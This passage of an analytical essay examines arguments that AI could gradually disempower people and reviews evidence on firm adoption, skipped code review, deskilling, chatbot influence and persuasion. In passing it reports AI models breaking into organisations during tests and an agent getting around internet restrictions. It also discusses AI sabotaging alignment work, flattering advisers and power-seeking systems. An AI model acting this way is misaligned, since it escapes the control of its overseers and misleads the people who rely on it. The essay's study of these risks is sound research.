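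The idea usefully corrects forecasts that assume people won't react to them. But Jedlička doesn't say how much redirection counts as a social singularity, so it would be hard to tell one from an ordinary political quarrel until long afterwards. He doesn't promise that resistance will succeed, and a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades. He also warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but that doesn't guarantee they will escape again when the technology may be cleverer than they are.

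### The reaction of 2026

The public debate in autumn 2026 fits his idea fairly well, because much of it was about something that had not happened. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a weekly digest of AI news, remarked that it suddenly seemed "not so crazy" that such a bill might pass.

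The companies' pauses look more like ordinary correction, since they followed actual failures. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions, and OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

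Governments moved in different directions, as Jedlička would expect. New York's law on advanced AI is due to take effect in January 2027. President Trump said in late September that he would never "stifle" AI. The accord he signed with six technology companies that month covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

All this is good evidence that people intervene as AI advances, but poor evidence that they would reverse a growing dependence on it. The companies delayed training and a new release, while their customers kept using the models they already had. The failures were also visible, like plane crashes, and societies correct visible failures most readily. A better test would be a hospital, ministry or bank that had come to rely on an AI system, decided it was relying on the system too much, and gave the work back to people.

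The optimists disagree about what should count as correction. Jedlička treats resistance to AI as a force that could check it. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they criticise people who defend existing arrangements for their own sake, such as by opposing self-driving cars or supporting bans on AI legal advice. Such a ban would keep more lawyers in practice but leave more people unable to afford a lawyer.

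### Does talk of extinction serve the industry?

Some critics think the alarm itself is the problem. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Ball argues that the industry has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. He thinks companies gain from the idea that a few brilliant men are making something too powerful for anyone else to understand. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to how news coverage decides who counts as an expert. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan, who lectures at Stanford, told Mounk that extinction by AI is "a made-up risk" taken from science fiction, about as worrying as an alien landing.

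A warning can be correct even if it benefits a company. Commercial self-interest is also a poor explanation for some of the warnings. Coxon resigned from his job, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. Butler and Wiener described the danger of machines long before an AI industry existed to benefit. AI also differs from the aliens in Kaplan's comparison because people are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop it.

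Ball's point about expertise is stronger. Knowing how to train a language model doesn't qualify anyone to predict how parliaments, unions or families will respond to it, and those responses matter at least as much as the technology in a slow loss of influence. Narayanan and Kapoor make a practical version of the complaint that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They argue that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, as people who fear superintelligence might recommend, would concentrate the market. Hospitals and ministries would then have fewer suppliers to turn to if one raised its prices or failed.

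## Would AI that serves its users faithfully prevent disempowerment?

Kulveit and colleagues say that getting individual AI systems to do what their designers intend is "not sufficient" to keep people in control. Several critics think it would do most of what is needed. For example, a ministry worried about depending too much on AI could ask an AI system for advice, and if the system did what the ministry wanted, it could point out which decisions the ministry would later regret.

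Their objection runs as follows:

1. An owner, voter or minister with a faithful AI system can ask it whether a decision will cost her influence later.
2. If it will, she can decide differently, and the system can help her find others who would do the same.
3. When machines do all the work, the income goes to whoever owns them, and the owners' AI systems can invest it as skilfully as anyone else's.
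4. So at least some people will keep both their wealth and their power to decide, unless the systems aren't faithful after all.

Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-enabled coups*, makes the fullest case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. He concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people. He can imagine everyone losing power even if AI is faithful, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

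Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised the same objection in forum replies. He doubted that the people running an organisation would hand control to an AI that didn't answer to them. Fabien Roger, another researcher, asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues for AI gods. The economist Tyler Cowen was also unconvinced, partly because he thought AI systems in China and America were unlikely to collude. Mowshowitz answered that the argument doesn't depend on collusion.

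An older argument by Christiano supports the third step. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, he supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. If people split into 99 groups, each as good as the AI at gaining influence, they should end up with 99% of the influence. The argument assumes that people can copy whatever the AI does and that they care as much as it does about the distant future. If the AI invested everything and people invested only a tenth of what they had, the AI's share would rise to about 9%.

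### Faithful to whom?

Firms and states will have AI systems too. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), Kulveit asks the reader to imagine suing a large company. The company can already hire better lawyers, but both sides rely on human brains, so a clever plaintiff might outwit it. If the plaintiff had a cheap AI model and the company had the best one running at full power, Kulveit would expect the plaintiff to lose. He also thinks a company's systems could share information and work together more easily than millions of personal assistants with different aims.

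The lawsuit may be less one-sided than this suggests. A tenant whose landlord has kept her deposit for no reason needs an adviser good enough to find the relevant law, and a better one might add little. But more skill could keep helping in a negotiation with no right answer, such as one over a trade deal. Kulveit admits the outcome isn't clear. His research group tried to study bargaining between AI systems of unequal power, but had to cut almost all of the work for lack of money.

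Critics reply that a company's AI serves its shareholders, who wouldn't want to lose their power. Kulveit thinks this overestimates the power of the people nominally in charge, who often serve the institution more than it serves them. His example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Its medieval predecessors collected money that the king could spend. Today it collects taxes in the king's name, but he has little say in how they are spent.

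A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. The history shows that a title can outlast the power it once carried, but these conflicts make it poor evidence that owners would lose their power without noticing.

### Can advisers solve collective problems?

Faithful advice can make a collective problem worse. In the earlier example of the 100 firms, an adviser that served only its own firm would recommend dropping human review. It would also recommend supporting a rule that bound all the firms, if one were available.

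Whether an AI's advice helps depends on why people haven't already agreed. Perhaps they hadn't seen the danger, or talks among so many parties would have taken too long. AI could remove both obstacles, but people would still be tempted to break an agreement.

Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that faithful advice was the "biggest reason for hope", but doubted it would be enough. He said that people saw the First World War coming and that their efforts to prevent it contributed to it. In a reply to Davidson, a co-author argued that cooperation usually produces a gain that nobody knows how to divide fairly. Each side's adviser might hold out for more.

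Davidson expects the leading states and companies to coordinate, because there are few of them and they deal with one another repeatedly. Suppose two states each gain 3 points a year while both limit how far they automate their armies. If one secretly cheats, it gains 5 points a year until the other finds out, and after that each gains 1. Over ten years, keeping the agreement brings a state 30 points. Cheating brings the same total if it stays hidden for five years, so a state comes out ahead only if it can hide the cheating for longer. Good inspection could therefore keep the agreement stable. But if two hidden years were enough to win a lasting military lead, the cheating state's yearly gain might never drop to 1.

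Inspection is also harder than it looks. Davidson, objecting to his own argument, points out that one country's AI would have to examine all of the other country's training data and code to be sure that nothing was hidden. The other country would refuse for fear that the inspecting AI would pass on its secrets, and it couldn't trust that AI without first inspecting it.

Leaders also have to take the advice for it to help. A co-author, citing the researcher Steven Byrnes, reminded Davidson that leaders often appoint bad advisers now. Byrnes uses the phrase "conservation of wisdom" to mean that an AI that only satisfies the preferences of unwise people will not make them wise. If half the world's governments signed a treaty on the advice of their AI systems and the other half thought it silly, the race would continue.

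Davidson's best reason for optimism doesn't extend to everyone, because a few dozen leaders could agree to keep control of their own AI systems without giving anyone else a say.

### Does owning capital protect people?

Kulveit and colleagues show that people could lose their wages, but Davidson sees no reason why AI should own the factories. Owners can let a system run a business without supervision and still collect the profit, so competition doesn't force them to give the business away. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could copy the systems cheaply until the wages barely covered the cost of computing, leaving the systems little to save. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that by this reasoning no company could grow, yet some earn more than their costs and build a lasting advantage. Davidson accepted that wages probably wouldn't fall that far.

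This protects people who own a lot, and most people don't. Some people also can't buy what they would need. A co-author said in the same exchange that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. The legal restriction also barred most AI systems, so it would concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest rather than transfer it to machines.

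Davidson suggests that governments could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. Unlike a basic income, this wouldn't need a new political decision every year, but people's share of the country's wealth could still shrink. For example, if capital earns 10% a year and the richest owners reinvest everything, their wealth grows by 10% a year, while the holdings of people who spend all their returns don't grow.

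| Share of returns a household spends | Its wealth after 20 years | Its wealth relative to an owner who spends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 times as large | Unchanged |
| Half | 2.7 times as large | Down to 39% |
| All | Unchanged | Down to 15% |

The scheme would prevent poverty, but ordinary households would still lose ground to anyone rich enough to save nearly everything.

Property already depends on the state to enforce it, and Davidson asked why AI would make that dependence greater. A co-author answered that people who can still earn wages can survive a theft. A household that gets 50 a year from work and 5 from savings loses 5 if the government seizes its savings. If the job has been automated and all 55 comes from savings, the household loses all its income. Large owners might protect small ones by resisting any law that made shares easier to confiscate, though they might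 accept a law that exempted their own.

### Serving wants that AI has shaped

An AI system may faithfully satisfy wants that it helped to create. Davidson expects people to keep control of culture as long as they have the money, because producers have to make what customers will pay for. Kulveit replies that economists usually take people's preferences as given, but culture largely determines them. He says anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan have influenced what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people behind them.

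Davidson answers that people who choose culture that helps them flourish will visibly do better, and others will copy them. That seems right for harms that show up within a few years, such as addiction to short videos. It is less convincing for a growing taste for leaving decisions to machines, which might make people richer and more admired for decades before it harmed them.

It isn't always clear what faithful service would be. Suppose a woman tells her assistant not to bother her with politics, and parliament is about to abolish her right to appeal against automated decisions. If the assistant keeps quiet, it obeys her, but she loses a right she would have cared about. If it warns her, it puts its own judgement above her instructions. Developers would have to decide which it should do, and customers might prefer an assistant that keeps quiet.

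### Does the argument need misaligned AI?

Kulveit says that aligned AI would not prevent disempowerment if "aligned" means that a system does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He accepts that it would if "aligned" means something much stronger, such as carrying out what humanity would want after careful reflection. Several other meanings fall between these two.

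| What AI systems do | How people could lose influence | Who could end up with it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow their owners' orders and advise them honestly | Owners and officials no longer need anyone else | A few people |
| Follow orders but tell users what they like to hear | Nobody gets an unwelcome warning in time | Perhaps nobody |
| Do well on work people can check and drift on the rest | Rivals use them anyway because safer systems cost more | Increasingly, the systems |
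| Seek power for themselves | They take it | The systems |

Davidson finds the middle two rows the most interesting, because they describe a danger that involves neither perfect service nor a bid for power. He doubts that those situations would last. People could set millions of AI researchers to work on alignment for years, and either the systems would improve or they would sabotage the work, which would put them in the last row. He concedes that alignment might get harder as AI takes on more complicated work. One of Kulveit's co-authors thinks it more likely that people will know how to align AI but won't, because doing so will make their systems slower or less capable.

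It therefore does seem that everybody would lose influence only if there were some misalignment, at least in the form of advisers that fail to warn their users about distant consequences. Most people could lose influence without any misalignment. It may make little difference to someone with no savings and no vote that counts whether forty people hold the power or no one does, although forty people could change their minds and give some of it back. Honest AI would help in the middle rows of the table, but only a wider distribution of ownership and political power would help in the first.

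### A parliament with faithful advisers

Imagine a parliament of 200 members, each with an AI adviser that is honest and does exactly what that member wants. The government introduces a 900-page bill to let an AI system run the benefits office. The advisers notice that a second copy of the same system would hear appeals against the first copy's decisions. Without advisers, only a few members might have found this out. Now all of them know, and a majority votes to give the appeals to human judges. The members have more influence than they would have without AI.

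Legislators are also better placed than the 100 firms, because a majority can bind everyone. If each member wants an exemption for her own district and the exemptions would ruin the scheme, the advisers can work out a rule that most members prefer, and the vote makes it law. But legislators can't bind a neighboring country, which might automate everything, cut its taxes and attract the companies.

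Over the next few years, the ministry proposes hundreds of changes to the benefits rules. Its AI system, which serves the ministry, has every claimant's records and far more computing power than the members' advisers. The advisers are faithful, but they see only what the ministry publishes. Members start approving changes they can't judge. Parliament could regain this influence by giving the advisers the same records and enough computing power. The US Congress did something similar in 1974, when it created its own budget office so it wouldn't have to rely on the president's figures.

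Parliament also needs its laws carried out, and Kulveit argues that using AI for this creates a dilemma. If the government's AI is aligned to the state as a whole, no human has real power over it, and people merely approve what it does. If it is aligned to one person, such as the president, the country has become a personal dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't foresee this and change the system's goals.

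A third possibility is that the system follows the law as parliament writes it and judges interpret it. A member of parliament could then leave almost every decision to machines without losing influence, as long as the law changed when she and her colleagues changed their minds. They could test this by passing a law that the system had advised against and checking whether the treatment of claimants changed. If judges and inspectors relied on the same system, though, parliament would have trouble finding out.

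Voters have the least protection. Each adviser serves a member of parliament, and a member who wants above all to keep her seat may use her adviser to redraw districts or wear down her opponents. Voters would need faithful advisers of their own. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that governments might allow citizens only "hobbled civilian versions", since few governments would tolerate AI that could organise an effective protest against them. So faithful AI could strengthen parliament against the ministry while weakening voters' control over parliament.

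A commenter on *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* proposes instead a giant parliament in which every citizen has an equally powerful AI representative. The government would have to run it and ban anyone from using stronger systems outside it. Kulveit likewise thinks that personal AI would help only slightly, and that people also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. Such a state would have to exist, and be hard to subvert, before it stopped needing its citizens' work.

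### Does handing over decisions mean handing over power?

Mowshowitz thinks that people will lose control even if everyone has a superintelligent AI that obeys only its user, because people and companies will get more of what they want by giving their AI a goal and letting it act freely. Those who insist on making their own decisions will lose to those who delegate them. Eventually, he argues, AI systems will control most resources and will no longer answer to human owners in practice.

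Greenblatt's reply is the strongest because it accepts nearly all of this. He thinks it is fine for AI to make the decisions, as long as people decide how the profits are spent. A faithful system could compete as ruthlessly as any rival and still defer to its owners on how to use the gains.

A critic asked Greenblatt to imagine two teams. One tells its AI to become as powerful as possible, and the other adds that people must stay in charge. The critic expected the first team to win. Greenblatt answered that with faithful AI the second team would lose almost nothing by adding the condition. He then considered a harder case in which the second team first had to spend a month on alignment, with only a 50% chance of success. If that team was equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, it would still be ahead after the delay a third of the time. Its chance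 of winning with its AI aligned would be one in six, compared with one in two if alignment took no time and was certain to succeed. He noted that this would be a failure to align AI in time, not gradual disempowerment.

The disagreement is largely about whether staying in charge reduces a group's wealth once or keeps slowing its growth. A group that starts as wealthy as its rivals, gives up 10% of its wealth once, and then grows as fast as they do stays 90% as wealthy as they are. If it instead grows by 9% a year while they grow by 10%, it is 63% as wealthy after 50 years and 16% as wealthy after 200.

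Mowshowitz is right that people who have to approve every decision will be too slow. But a general can let machines decide each shot and still decide whether to continue the war. This barely slows him down, as long as the machines stop when he orders a ceasefire. Mowshowitz gives less reason to think that competition would make owners give up that kind of control. He also expects many people to release AI systems that belong to nobody, but that would be a choice, and a law could forbid it. Greenblatt therefore seems to have the stronger argument on whether owners would lose power. His reply is much less reassuring for everyone else, and he grants that power could become very unequal.

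### What evidence would change their minds?

Experiments could settle part of the dispute by having cheap AI advisers bargain for individuals against expensive ones representing companies. If the cheap advisers got nearly as good a deal as the expensive ones, Kulveit would have less reason to expect individuals to lose. If they consistently lost heavily, personal advisers would be hard to rely on without also equalising the two sides' computing power.

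Davidson wants concrete examples of strong incentives to harm people, such as by ending food production, and some measure of how strong those incentives are. He should also become more worried if companies with truthful AI systems kept losing customers to companies with flattering ones, or if leaders ignored their AI's warnings that they were losing control. Kulveit and Mowshowitz should become less worried if rival states let each other inspect their AI systems and then kept an agreement that required them to give something up.

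Much also depends on how much keeping people in charge slows a company's growth, and for how long. If companies that let their owners overrule the AI kept growing as fast as those that didn't, Greenblatt's single cost would look realistic. If they still grew more slowly after years of alignment research, that would favour Mowshowitz's view.

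## What has been measured about dependence on AI

Researchers have measured how much work people hand over to AI, how well people do without it after using it, and how far it changes their minds. Most of this evidence concerns the loss of competence, one of the two losses in Kaczynski's argument. The other, the loss of the option to stop using AI, is harder to observe because hardly any organisation that relies heavily on AI has tried to stop. Nobody seems to have measured how much a company slows down when its owners can overrule its AI.

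### How much work people hand over

About 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a nationally representative Census Bureau survey. Weighted by employment, the figure is 32%, because large firms use AI more. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, it reached 50% to 60%. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) puts the overall share between 17% and 20% from December to early May, and 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. These expectations deserve some trust, since the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption in mid-2025 matched firms' plans from the start of that year.

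These surveys show how common AI is, but not how much anyone depends on it. A firm that drafts advertisements with a chatbot and a bank that couldn't process a loan without AI both count as users. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. The trend is also hard to read because in November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to use in any business function. Individuals report more use than firms do. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, estimates that about 41% of people used generative AI for work in November 2025. Part of the gap arises because each firm counts once, however many people it employs. Some employees may also use chatbots that their managers don't count.

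Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. These are the companies' own figures about products they sell. The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of who makes the decisions, since an engineer who specifies a program in detail decides much more than one who asks for something that works. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve work in Anthropic's sense without understanding it. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

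### Whether people still check the code

Programmers usually submit a change to shared software as a "pull request", which colleagues can read, comment on and approve. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. The paper uses records of 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it was labelling about 90% of its changes as written by AI, and the number of pull requests per reviewer had about doubled.

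| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The company gave up a lot of human checking without an obvious loss of quality. The share of changes that engineers had to reverse did not rise, and in the weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This is closer to the drift Kaczynski described than to the example of the 100 firms, where dropping review harmed everybody.

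However, He and colleagues say that their measures miss incidents and code that is becoming harder to maintain, so harm could be building up unseen. They also studied a single company, which paid for AI tools without limits and whose developers chose when to start using them.

Studies of public software projects show even less checking. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Most of the AI-written ones received no review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place. Because the comparison was within projects, the difference can't simply be that AI users work on projects where nobody reviews anything. But a programmer who steered an agent step by step may have checked its work before submitting it, and that checking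 would not be recorded as a review.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports a more worrying result. When people worked with AI, changes from contributors with little responsibility for a project got faster approval and less scrutiny than changes from its core members. One would expect reviewers to check the less involved contributors' code more closely.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis that seems to contradict these findings. Across 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. Both results could be true, because the analysis covers only code that somebody reviewed. People may leave most AI-written changes unreviewed and go through more rounds on the rest.

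Bodkin and colleagues studied leading open-source AI projects, where an unnoticed fault could affect many later systems. They found that output had grown and that people wrote fewer review comments per line of code, and far fewer for accounts that run many automated agents. Comments per line would also fall if changes got longer and reviewers gave each one the same attention as before. At the company He and colleagues studied, the typical change grew from 35 lines to 61. So the measure probably exaggerates the loss of attention per change, though that doesn't reduce the amount of unread code.

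### What happens to skills

Doctors at four Polish clinics began using AI in late 2021 to help them spot growths during colonoscopies. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies these doctors performed without AI before and after its introduction. Beforehand, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, the figure was 22.4% of 648 patients. That is about 60 fewer patients per 1,000, with a wide plausible range of 16 to 105.

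This is the best-known evidence that experienced professionals can get worse at their work when they use AI, but the study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, who studies AI in medicine at Queen Mary University of London, warns that other factors may have influenced the result. Workload may be one, because the clinics did many more colonoscopies in the second period and tired doctors may miss more.

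Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that he thought overreliance was partly responsible. A doctor used to waiting for the software to highlight a growth may look less carefully but still be able to recognise one. That habit might fade soon after the software was removed, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. The study can't distinguish the habit from lost skill, because the doctors kept using AI with other patients throughout the second period.

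The evidence about learners comes from stronger experiments. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. In four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. All of them then took a test without help.

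The pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but did 17% worse on the test. Those with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI. So the harm depended on how the chatbot worked, and a school could avoid it without banning AI. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have overestimated how much both groups had learnt. The trial covered one school and a few weeks of one subject, so it doesn't show whether the pupils would have caught up later.

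Adults learning something new seem to face a similar problem. Bodkin and colleagues report an experiment in which Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly gave some programmers AI help while they learnt an unfamiliar software library. The help weakened their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it didn't make them significantly faster. FutureEd describes a working paper of June 2026, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*. One of its authors fears that pupils may be giving up the effort of thinking in every subject. That paper is not yet peer-reviewed, and none of these studies follows anyone for years.

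### Does losing skills mean losing autonomy?

Joshua Krook argued in *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) that losing skills could lead to a slow, irreversible loss of autonomy. He expects people to stop relying on human judgement, creativity and even leadership as AI outperforms them in more areas. They would then lose abilities they now take for granted, including critical thinking and decision-making.

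The colonoscopy and mathematics studies support one step in this argument, that people who get help with a task may do it worse alone. They provide much less evidence about whether losing particular skills weakens judgement in general, since a doctor who misses more adenomas can still decide how to vote or whether to change jobs.

*Who's in Charge?* argues that losing a skill disempowers a person only if she needed the skill to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to her or to act on it. By this standard, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation has lost a skill without losing any power over her life.

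The colonoscopy result is harder to classify, because a doctor using AI may find more growths than she ever did alone, and her patients would be better off. But if she can't find growths herself, she can't check whether the software has missed one. That would be a loss of control over one decision at work. Krook's argument requires many such losses to add up to a person who can't decide for herself, which he predicts but does not measure. The programmers who read less code support his argument better, because they stop practising the skill of evaluating what AI has done.

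### Influence on beliefs and decisions

*Who's in Charge?* also contains the largest study of how a chatbot might affect people's judgement. Researchers from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and ACS Research, two of whom had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't truly her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

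The researchers could rarely tell someone's real values from a transcript, so they mostly measured "potential", meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could have one of these effects. Another Claude model rated each conversation from none to severe. Anthropic reports approximate rates.

| Kind of potential | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
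| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to it | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 1 in 2,500 conversations showed severe reliance, such as a user saying she couldn't get through the day without the chatbot. Rates of severe cases are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean about 76,000 cases a day. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and under 1% of those about software.

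Users usually asked for this. They wanted to know whether they were in the wrong or what to write to a partner, and the chatbot answered. In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval fell below average when users had apparently acted against their own values, and some wrote that they should have trusted their intuition. But users who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it still approved of the conversations.

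That difference affects whether people can be expected to correct AI when it serves them badly. Someone who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, but someone who now believes her neighbours are spying on her doesn't. The ratings also suggest that training a chatbot on approval alone could encourage such conversations. However, when the researchers selected answers using one of Anthropic's own models of what people prefer, the rate of disempowering answers changed little.

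The study has serious limits. It covers one company's chatbot, and the researchers saw only single conversations, so they couldn't follow users over time. The rating model came within one level of people's ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Severe cases are so rare that wrongly classing just 1 in 2,000 conversations as severely distorting beliefs would account for about two-thirds of the reported rate. Among conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether the chatbot, its users or their rating habits had changed.

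Experiments on persuasion can measure influence more directly, because researchers ask people what they think before and after. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper on champion debaters and canvassers, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours on average.

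AI was apparently more persuasive than the debaters because it could supply more claims. It wrote almost 300 words per reply and answered within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of the claims were wrong.

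These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, the effect of AI had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

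One conversation therefore seems to have little lasting effect. The experiments didn't test people who consult the same assistant every day, whose situation is different. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and they may have been more attentive to political messages than people usually are.

### Doing without AI

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in the spring of 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared the GitHub output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the block and then recovered.

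The same study found a rise in the use of tools for getting around internet blocks, so some programmers may have recovered within days because they got ChatGPT back, rather than because they could easily do without it. The early fall might reflect the time they spent setting those tools up.

*The heterogeneous productivity effects of generative AI*, which uses a larger sample of 36,000 GitHub users, reports that the quantity and quality of less experienced Italians' output rose after the ban. These beginners may have been losing time on wrong answers they couldn't recognise. Experienced programmers' output didn't change much, except for small effects on routine tasks. The two studies' results are hard to reconcile, and neither suggests that Italian programmers had become unable to work without ChatGPT.

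Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis (2023) and the National University of Singapore studied the share prices of Italian firms during the country's ban on ChatGPT and concluded that the ban had hurt productivity. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and can't show whether a firm could have adapted. ChatGPT was also only four months old when Italy blocked it, so few firms can have reorganised their work around it.

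There seems to be no comparable study of the outages and withdrawn models of 2025 and 2026, although dependence should be much greater by now. The company that He and colleagues studied stopped using Cursor, one of its two main AI coding tools, in February 2026. Its output kept rising because most developers had already moved to the other tool. The company could evidently change suppliers, but it did not test working without AI coding tools.

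### Jobs and income

Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI making people's labour dispensable, which should eventually show up in employment and pay. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who study US payroll records, reported in August 2026 that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find widespread displacement, but a gap that large among beginners still matters because they are the people who would later check AI's work.

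The cause of the gap is uncertain. Software companies hired unusually many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which would also have hurt young programmers most. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours, and found almost no effect on either. But an average across all ages could hide a fall among new recruits, and their data end before agents could do much programming.

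Labour's share of income provides even less evidence so far. The US share is near the bottom of its usual range, but its gradual decline began in about 2000, two decades before chatbots, so AI can't explain it. If AI starts to replace labour on a large scale, the effect might be hard to distinguish from that older trend for the first few years.

### From individuals to institutions

After a few weeks or months of using AI, people can get worse at working without it, and some like conversations that put their own judgement at risk. The institutions they belong to can still respond. A hospital whose doctors get worse at finding adenomas can have them work without AI on some days. A school can replace a chatbot that gives answers with one that gives hints. These remedies are available as long as someone notices the problem and is willing to pay for them.

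A rough calculation suggests what it would take for the software company to return to its earlier level of review. For every 100 changes its developers made in early 2025, they were making about 310 by April 2026. Reviewers commented on about 39 of the original 100 and about 65 of the 310. They were doing more careful review than before, but AI had increased the amount of code much faster. To comment on the same proportion as in early 2025, they would have to cover about 121 changes, nearly twice as many as they did. The company could still do this by hiring or reassigning reviewers, or restore the proportion by letting its developers produce less, though either would be expensive.

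That estimate assumes the reviewers can still read code as well as they used to, which the studies of skill give reason to doubt. It also leaves out pressure from competitors, which none of these studies measures.

Bodkin and colleagues propose audits to test whether competence is disappearing. Independent auditors would pick a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI's help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for checking advanced AI that makes such an explanation a condition of continuing. Annual audits would show whether people's understanding of the work was declining, at least in the companies that agreed to them.

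An institution can test whether it is able to stop using AI only by stopping somewhere. A hospital group could switch its AI software off for six months in a few randomly chosen departments and compare their results and costs with the rest. If the doctors returned to their old standard within two months, the hospital would know roughly what it takes to keep the option of stopping. If they were still missing more adenomas than before at the end of the six months, despite retraining, it would have reason to protect the skill of its other doctors before they too had worked with AI for years.

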